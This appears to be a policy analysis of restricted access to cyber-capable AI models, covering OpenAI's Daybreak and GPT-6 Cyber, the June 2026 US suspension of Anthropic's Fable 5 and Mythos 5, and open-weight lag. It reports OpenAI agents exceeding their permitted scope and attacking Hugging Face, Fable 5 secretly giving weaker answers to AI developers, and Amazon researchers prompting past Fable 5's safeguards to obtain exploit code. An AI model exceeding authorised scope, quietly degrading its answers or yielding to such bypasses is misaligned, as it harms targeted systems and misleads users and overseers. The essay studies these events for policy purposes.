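In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, could build zero-day exploits of every severity, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. A model with the second ability could do all of an intruder's work, whereas a High model might only assist an intruder.

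After pausing some of its work on Astra, OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level on 1 September. It began releasing Astra two days later but limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group.

OpenAI thus avoided withholding the whole model, which Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. A programmer or scientist with no interest in hacking could use most of Astra's capabilities in September. But this approach depends more on safeguards, because anybody who gets past them on the public service reaches a model with Critical abilities. Anthropic had far fewer accounts to watch when it restricted the whole model.

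On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised vulnerability research. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This kind of control over behaviour had failed in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In OpenAI's tests, run without the safety instructions that the model has in normal use, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its permitted scope in only 0.07% of the runs that OpenAI graded. The previous cyber model had done so in 5.51%. But its training included a simulation of the July incident, according to The Vanguard USA, so the model may do less well in situations unlike its training.

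OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Red customers. Its early users included Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reported that OpenAI made the older GPT-5.6-Cyber available to all Red customers on the same day. Some customers had had access to that model since August, so others may have waited about twelve weeks after passing OpenAI's checks.

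In August, OpenAI described some open-weight models as only a few months behind the frontier in cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). If that estimate is right, a twelve-week wait could use up much of the time in which a restricted model gives defenders an advantage.

### Users admitted and flaws repaired

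By 3 September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That is about ten times the number of organisations in Project Glasswing in June. However, one organisation may have several workspaces, and most users may have had access only to Blue. The 2,000 are at most about 1% of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expected to need such tools.

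OpenAI's April and September announcements don't report how many people applied, how long they waited, how many the company rejected or how many approved accounts were abused. OpenAI said in November that attempts to misuse its models had increased, but the press accounts don't include a number. Without the number of applicants, readers can't tell whether the programme admits almost everyone who applies or only a small fraction.

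OpenAI has published more about repairs. Under Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits, experts check the models' findings and help develop patches for open-source software. OpenAI reports on its *Daybreak* page 1,885 findings in 65 projects and 661 patches, 458 of which maintainers have accepted. The accepted patches equal 24% of the findings, while maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by early November.

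The two percentages aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's count of findings may include false alarms, and OpenAI worked with a tenth as many projects, perhaps ones whose maintainers were especially willing to help. But maintainers accepted 69% of the patches OpenAI produced, which suggests that a tested repair is more useful to an overloaded volunteer than a report alone.

The results for GPT-6 Cyber are less clear. OpenAI says that the model helped to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. International Business Times reports that OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings to maintainers with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA, relaying CyberScoop, instead says that the owners of the affected software had received reports of all the flaws and patched them. The Vanguard USA also relays TechCrunch's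 report that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 potential issues, at a cost of $1.2 million. These prepared patches should not count as repairs yet.

The best evidence of a timely benefit is a case from Poland, because it connects a model's help to protection against real attacks and not just to a count of findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how the national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik's network routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they prevented attacks it had observed. However, OpenAI chose this example to promote its programme, and people directed and checked the work.

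### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

The proof about copyable context is a reason to rely on credentials, but only while attackers rarely have them. The approved-network rule makes a stolen password less useful to a thief working from elsewhere. It does less against an intruder who already controls a computer inside the hospital, whose requests would come from the approved network.

Checking what the user is authorised to do could help in some of these cases. If the hospital has permission to test only its own systems, an attempt to attack a bank should stand out. But an intruder who wants to damage the hospital would attack systems the hospital is allowed to test. Requiring a second person to approve the riskiest work might stop such an attack, but it would also cause delays in a real emergency.

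Identity checks do little against dishonest insiders, and many more people will use the models through OpenAI's partners. In August, OpenAI named sixteen companies, including Accenture, IBM, KPMG and CrowdStrike, that could use Daybreak on their customers' behalf. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) reports that safeguards can include identity checks, logging and human oversight, but that no fixed set applies to every job. The partner and its customer define the limits of each engagement. This suits unusual work, but it requires customers with little security knowledge to help set the terms.

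### Monitoring and privacy

The records OpenAI uses to catch misuse may contain a defender's most sensitive information. Hugging Face's responders chose to keep attack data and stolen credentials on their own machines, and a hospital's logs may also contain patient records. Customers can opt out of having OpenAI train models on their Daybreak activity, according to The Vanguard USA. Opting out doesn't stop OpenAI from keeping the records.

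NATO has sent and received up to 300 billion tokens a month through OpenAI's models as part of its security work. If OpenAI kept detailed records of such work, an intruder who gained access to them could learn where many defenders were weak. OpenAI could reduce this risk by deleting records quickly or letting an independent monitor hold them, but quick deletion would make it harder to detect misuse that unfolds slowly. A defender that can't allow any of its data to be retained may have to run a less capable model on its own systems.

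### Foreign defenders and small organisations

OpenAI's April plan to extend Trusted Access to governments referred to "the US and its allies", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. By November, OpenAI had given access to NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry was using Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. A hospital in a country without close ties to the United States would still benefit when these agencies fixed software it also used, but it is much less clear how it would get help with its own network.

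Small organisations have a clearer route in the United States. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access for use over six months, giving priority to water and electricity providers, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It also began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports public-sector defenders. The pilot is meant to train an initial group and help them check and repair flaws.

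Training can prepare defenders to use a model, which access alone does not. Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that a vendor's decision to admit a company doesn't show that the company is ready. A water utility needs someone who can tell which findings are real and fix those flaws without interrupting the supply. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities access, technical help and up to $1 million in free credits. OpenAI says their teams confirmed fixes while the water systems kept running. The larger subsidy is due to run out around March 2027, and a utility that depends on it may then have to pay the full price.

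OpenAI relies on partners as intermediaries for organisations that can't run a model. The partner keeps the model and gives the customer the findings, as a security company could do for the hospital. TechInformed points out that this shifts more of the risk of poor oversight onto the partners. It also leaves the hospital dependent on the partner's prices and priorities. But a hospital without a security specialist already depends on outside help, and a partner with a better model can probably do more for it.

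### OpenAI as gatekeeper

OpenAI says it does not think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promises clear, objective criteria and wants to automate more of the checks. A published rule admitting any applicant with valid ID and a clean record would limit OpenAI's discretion more than Anthropic's hand-picked list limited Anthropic's.

Willison was unconvinced, because users who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to fill in a separate application. His objection has become stronger as OpenAI has added tiers. Users can get the lowest tier by passing an automatic identity check, but OpenAI chooses which organisations use its strongest models first. OpenAI therefore has the most discretion over the decisions that can most affect a defender's safety or a security company's business.

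OpenAI's blueprint of 21 October, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, gives governments a larger role. It describes a "defender's window", a brief period when advances in AI can favour defenders before strong attack capabilities spread. It says governments should require model developers, hosting services, businesses that deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for investment in cybersecurity and stronger public institutions, and attributes some of today's weakness to old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance.

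Duties to secure a system could push negligent companies to repair flaws that an AI model has already found. They could also burden small hospitals, which may lack the money to comply, so these duties have to come with investment. Making admission to Daybreak fair would still require an independent body like the one Anthropic suggested when it launched Glasswing.

### Whether gating costs defenders more than attackers

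Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer and head of security at AISLE, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. She begins with the best case for restrictions. A capable model offers years of expertise through a simple interface, so restricting it can keep less skilled people from carrying out sophisticated attacks. Even an imperfect barrier may delay attacks by raising attackers' costs.

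She replies that defenders and attackers start from different positions. Defenders are short of time, staff and tools and need approval for what they buy, while attackers rarely worry about budgets or procurement rules. She compares restrictions on AI with the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she says mainly delayed defenders. She thinks policymakers should ask whether the total benefit to defence exceeds the advantage to attackers, not only whether a tool could help an attacker.

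That is the right question, but the comparison with encryption doesn't settle it. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that builds exploits can be used to harm others directly. Her argument is also stronger against models that refuse everyone than against verified access, which is meant to exempt defenders from those refusals. Verified access still holds back people who have to wait for approval or never get it, but Baloo doesn't measure by how much.

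Cory Ondrejka, chief technology officer of the military software company Onebrief, makes a similar complaint in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026). He argues that attackers use stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software, while American defenders work through authorisation, procurement and audits. He acknowledges that Onebrief has a commercial interest in the rules he wants. AISLE also has one, since it sells AI security tools and would benefit from easier access to strong models. OpenAI benefits too, because verification makes it safer to sell powerful models and subsidised access may turn small organisations into paying customers.

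Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, instead proposes making strong cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, then monitoring for abuse and responding quickly. He expects attackers to avoid closed models because dedicated teams would watch for them and block them. If he is right, identity checks add delay while preventing little harm. But OpenAI reports a rise in misuse attempts, which suggests that at least some attackers do try closed models.

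Saxe's approach seems better suited to code review and log analysis, where mistakenly helping an attacker usually does limited damage. Checking users first is easier to justify for building exploits, where a single answer may be all an attacker needs. To judge whether OpenAI has drawn the line between Blue and Red in the right place, it would help to have its figures on how long legitimate applicants wait, how many never get access, and how often someone with an approved account attacks a system without permission.

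## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

OpenAI and Anthropic had each decided which defenders could use their strongest models, but in June 2026 the US government took that decision away from Anthropic for 18 days. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

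News reports disagree about how long this lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts two weeks, while Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, counts about three. The documents and statements that the government and Anthropic issued at the time give these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on AI and cybersecurity |
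| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Project Glasswing partners |
| 11 June | Anthropic apologises for a hidden limit in Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order and disables both models |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

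### The policy Trump had just set

Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) that Trump had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. In the order he signed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

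Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Ten days after the order, Commerce required a licence for two of them. Commerce relied on older export law, so it did not formally contradict the order, but a developer reading the order on 2 June had little reason to expect a licence requirement. The voluntary framework also did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out.

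Later that week Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It concerns the government's own use of AI and does not mention export controls. Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay", and to ensure that no company could switch off a system that US forces depended on. He also gave agencies 120 days to arrange to help AI companies counter distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers their models give. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) reads the order and the memorandum together as a turn towards caution. That reading fits the order better than the memorandum.

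### Fable 5's refusals and its hidden limit

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a distillation attempt, they passed it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and the user got a notice. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked many requests it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider than at any earlier launch.

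Users complained quickly. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the filters as apparently "quite sensitive", but also reports Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus. Both can be true because most people don't use a chatbot for security work, so a filter could stop nearly every security question and still leave 95% of sessions unaffected.

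A fourth limit made Fable 5 give deliberately weaker answers, without notice, to people building frontier AI models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to the passage in the 319-page system card where Anthropic had described this. Anthropic's reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. On 11 June it told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make the limit visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether.

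The hidden limit did not cover security work, and Anthropic does not connect it to the government's order in its later timeline of the suspension. Still, a hidden limit would be worse for a defender than a refusal, because the defender might act on a weakened answer instead of trying another model.

### The report from Amazon

Commerce acted after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had used prompts to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

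*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two incompatible accounts of what followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, called the result the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the day of the order, says that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known.

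Anthropic's first statement did not mention the exploit code, which the company acknowledged on 30 June. By then it had also tested other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model that Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report, including Amazon and the government, could repeat the test.

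The government has released less information that can be checked. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), testified to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global's account of the hearing contains no findings from that evaluation.

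If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to act, Commerce used its strongest tool only after asking for something milder. If he is wrong, Anthropic lost its newest products without a chance to fix a fault that it then fixed in less than three weeks. Four House members, two from each party, raised this question in a letter to Commerce on 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

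### Why a rule about nationality shut out everyone

The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. An internet address gives a rough location, but the ban depended on nationality, so it covered a French engineer on a temporary visa in Chicago and not an American in Paris. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that when a company builds a model into its own software, Anthropic may know which company is paying but not who is using the software.

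This explains the shutdown of Fable 5 better than the shutdown of Mythos 5. Anthropic referred to a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, which can only mean Fable 5. Mythos 5 had gone to a small number of partners that Anthropic had already vetted. These partners could probably have sorted their staff by nationality within days, but the order didn't give them that long. Rozenshtein also warned that a ban on foreign employees could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

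When Commerce relaxed the rule, it dropped the nationality test for some organisations. Its letter of 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Access to Mythos 5 then depended on whether the government trusted the organisation. Glasswing already worked in much the same way, except that Anthropic chose the organisations.

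### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell an individual company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. They avoid months of public rulemaking, and Kessler testified that, unlike ordinary licence decisions, they don't need other departments' approval.

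Lutnick cited two provisions. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave Commerce some factual basis for that worry, given the models' reported abilities. But the order applied equally to nationals of countries outside the second provision, such as Canada.

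A more basic problem is that people who use Fable 5 never receive the model itself, which stays on the provider's computers and sends back only answers. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

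The government could reply that access amounts to a slow release, because a foreign laboratory could use distillation to extract much of a model's ability from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein considers a second reply the government could make, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build a cyber weapon. That could justify blocking those answers, but it is a weak basis for blocking a recipe or a translation, and the letter named the models, not any kind of answer.

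Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

### What ended the suspension

In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. The word "now" implies that something had changed. Anthropic's account suggests two changes, though Anthropic does not call either a formal condition.

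Anthropic introduced a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also committed to giving the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, telling officials promptly about serious bypasses, and contributing staff and computing power to joint research. Some of these commitments extend work already under way.

Anthropic concedes that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so ordinary users lost usable capability. If the company's tests are right, the technique the classifier blocks gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from less capable models such as Opus 4.8.

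Anthropic's wide safety margin contributed to the problem. When a developer blocks more harmless requests, users have more ways to get harmless answers that it meant to block, and each of these is technically a bypass. Anthropic says the Amazon technique was one of them. A government that responds to every bypass in the same way would therefore be hardest on cautious developers and give them a reason to block less.

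Anthropic has proposed a severity scale to help governments tell minor bypasses from serious ones. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion and low on the second. It might score higher on the other two if it really consisted of little more than asking the model to fix some code. The scale is sensible, but Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and an agency that relied on it would want its own staff to score bypasses.

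### The effect on OpenAI's next model

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had shown officials the model beforehand, and they had asked it to limit the release. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected wider release within weeks.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the government barred the public release, whereas OpenAI described a request. After the suspension of Anthropic's models two weeks earlier, the difference may have been small. Kessler made a similar point in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

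The government thus gained a good deal of control over releases without a new law. The threat of suspension may also discourage people from reporting problems. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a developer that finds a dangerous biological ability in its next model might hesitate to tell the administration. Outside researchers could hesitate too, because a company that finds a minor weakness in a supplier's model may not want to risk losing the model for three weeks by reporting it.

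### What defenders lost

Defenders lost little when Fable 5 disappeared. Its classifiers were already passing much of their work to Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout.

Mythos 5 was the greater loss. Its partners had used it for three days when the order cut them off. Some US organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure got it back after two weeks. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating over access for the rest, including all its international partners. All the partners probably still had Mythos Preview, because the company said the order did not affect its other models. If so, they lost the improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 for between two weeks and about a month.

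For open-source software, even that may not have delayed many repairs. Maintainers already had a long backlog of reported flaws, and at their usual pace they would have fixed fewer than 60 in 18 days. Companies that find and repair flaws in their own code had more to lose from an interruption, because they can act on a finding the same day.

In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, former Defense Department official Matthew Ferren argues that the restrictions caused widespread uncertainty in the cybersecurity market and risked wasting a brief chance to repair American networks before China had a comparable model. He relays estimates that China's best models are three to eight months behind, so the 18-day suspension would be between 7% and 20% of the lead. But he names no project that stopped and no flaw that went unfixed because of the order. Greenberg Traurig advised its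 clients on moving work to other models, which suggests that some needed to, but the firm does not report who did.

His evidence of diplomatic harm is a little more specific. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. A foreign hospital or utility has to plan for the chance that Washington will cut off its security tools overnight, and it may choose a weaker model it can run itself.

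Neither Lutnick's statement nor Kessler's reported testimony identifies an attack that the order stopped. The order may still have stopped one, since the government may keep such evidence secret. But Anthropic's tests suggest that an attacker who lost this technique could have done the same things with another model right away.

### The case for acting at once

The government's decision looks better when judged by what officials could have known on 12 June. Fable 5 had been public for three days. A partner that both sides trusted had shown that the model's safeguards could fail, and nobody could yet be certain how extensive the failure was. Anthropic had found no universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it expected that someone eventually would. Anthropic itself described the model behind the safeguards as better at attacking software than nearly any human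 expert.

Given that uncertainty, suspension has the advantage of being reversible. If the ban is a mistake, users lose access for some weeks, whereas a mistaken delay could let a foreign intelligence service build attacks that no later order would undo. Ordinary rulemaking would have taken months. Officials also had reason to doubt Anthropic's control over access, because outsiders had reportedly been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced.

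This is a good argument for a short suspension of Fable 5, but it weakens each day, because comparing Fable 5 with other public models on the flaws in the Amazon report should not take long. It is a much weaker argument for the ban on Mythos 5. The Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, whereas Mythos 5's partners already had a version with fewer safeguards, by design and with the government's knowledge. The report gave no reason to trust those partners less. Concern about unauthorised users is a better reason for the ban, but Commerce could have addressed it by requiring tighter checks on accounts. On the public evidence, the Mythos 5 ban was the least justified part of the order, and it also hurt defenders most.

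### The case for wide access

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in security, objects to the whole approach. He argues that attackers could already break into most networks when they chose to, as the professional testers his employers hired usually did. If a shortage of unknown flaws had been holding attackers back, he reasons, AI tools should have caused a visible surge in breaches, and they had not. Defenders have far more work than people to do it, so he thinks cheap automated labour should help them more than it helps attackers. He wants students, open-source developers and ordinary security teams to have frontier models, because they will build the tools that turn a model's abilities into reliable defence.

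His point about labour is persuasive. The lack of a surge in attacks is weaker evidence, because Anthropic had kept its most capable attacking model from the public since April. Attacks might have stayed flat because attackers didn't need such a model, or because they couldn't get one.

Saxe accepts that locking down a model could one day be right, if the evidence supports it. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set by law and grounded in technical facts. So the disagreement with Commerce is largely about how much proof is needed before a model is taken offline, and who must provide it.

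### Encryption in the 1990s and Wassenaar in 2013

Saxe, like Jaya Baloo of AISLE, compares restrictions on AI with the US export controls on encryption. Until 1996 the US government classified strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits, so Netscape offered a weaker version of its browser abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days.

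US export controls on encryption delayed strong encryption for foreign users by several years but did not keep it from determined adversaries, because programmers outside the United States could write their own. President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules in 1996, and in January 2000 Commerce allowed companies to export most retail products with keys of any length after a technical review. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still force many websites and browsers to fall back on the old, weak export-grade keys.

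A second precedent is closer because it concerned tools for attack. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of then 41 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to control systems for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. When Commerce published draft American rules in May 2015, security researchers protested that they might need a licence to discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague. Commerce withdrew the draft. Japan had already adopted the controls, and in 2015 Hewlett-Packard pulled out of sponsoring a contest in Tokyo for finding flaws in phones because of the legal uncertainty.

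Wassenaar members amended the text in December 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The American rule took effect in March 2022, with a broad exception for ordinary security work and tighter limits on sales to certain governments. Saxe describes the history of dual-use security tools as a series of wins for openness. Wassenaar fits that description only partly, because researchers won an exemption for defensive work but the controls on intrusion tools survived.

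A hosted model differs from exported code in ways that favour each side. Nobody can recall a program once copies are abroad, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours and brought it back unchanged except for a classifier. A control on a hosted model can therefore work, at least against people who have no substitute. However, the provider can also monitor how customers use the model and close a single account, which no exporter of encryption could do, so a total ban is harder to justify. The order of 12 June also took Fable 5 from Americans, whereas the encryption rules let them keep the strong version of Netscape's browser.

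The Wassenaar countries needed four years to agree on an exemption for defenders, while Commerce issued one for its trusted partners in two weeks. But the Wassenaar exemption is a published rule that any security researcher can rely on. Commerce put its exemption in a letter to one company, so a hospital can't look up whether it would qualify next time.

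## Open-weight models and how long a restriction lasts

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody could do that to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face's responders used, because anyone can have a copy. A restriction on a closed model therefore holds attackers back only until someone publishes an open-weight model with similar abilities. After that, the restriction still limits the closed model's customers, including defenders, while attackers can use the open model. The protection that a scheme like Project Glasswing provides depends on how long it takes for such an open model to appear and how much defenders repair before then.

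### How far open-weight models lag

The best-known general estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

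The estimated lag depends on what counts as significantly better. Epoch recalculated the index on many random resamples of the scores, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required a higher central estimate instead, the lag grew to six months. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

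For cyber defence, open-weight models' lag in attack skill matters more. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found GLM-5.2's cyber skill similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months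 earlier.

Later estimates of the lag range from three to seven months. Mozilla, which advocates open models, put it at 4.4 months in September, based on the length of task that models can complete (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, as the strongest open-weight model. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on general scores and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Cyber skill may therefore spread about half as fast as general ability, although Epoch and Raschka used different methods.

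Averages like these are a poor guide after a sudden jump in capability. AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest advances it had seen. Closed models' head start over Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights were due in late July, was running out for attacks on weak networks but had much longer to go for building exploits. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Anthropic announced the first model to complete it. But it never gained full control in ExploitBench's 41 Chrome tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

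GLM-5.3 narrowed the second gap within weeks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Z.ai, its developer, ran the tests, but its scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 agree with those the two governments obtained.

### What a head start is worth

An invented example shows how the lag and the speed of repair combine. Suppose a new model can find flaws in a large group of systems, and attackers have nothing comparable for the first $T$ months. If the number of unrepaired systems halves every $h$ months, the share repaired before attackers catch up is

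$$R = 1 - 2^{-T/h}$$

Let the halving time be 3 months when only a few defenders have the model, and 1.5 months when many do.

| Access | Repaired after 2 months | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ($h = 3$) | 37% | 60% | 80% |
| Wide ($h = 1.5$) | 60% | 84% | 96% |

Wide access gives the better result in every column, but it may also shorten the defenders' head start. More accounts give attackers more chances to get past the safeguards, and give rival developers more answers to train their own models on. If attackers catch up after 2 months under wide access, defenders will have repaired 60% by then, the same share as under narrow access with a 4-month head start.

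The two policies tie because only the ratio of the head start to the halving time, $T/h$, matters, and wide access has halved both. Wide access does better whenever it shortens the halving time by a larger proportion than it shortens the head start.

### What would change the result

The halving time is probably too short for open-source software. By November, maintainers had repaired at most 39% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by May, which implies a halving time of at least seven months. With a halving time of seven months, a four-month head start is long enough to repair only a third of the systems.

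Wider access also can't speed up repair much if overworked maintainers limit how fast it can go. If it cut the halving time only from 3 months to 2.5, the head start under wide access would have to last 3.3 months to allow as much repair as a 4-month head start under narrow access.

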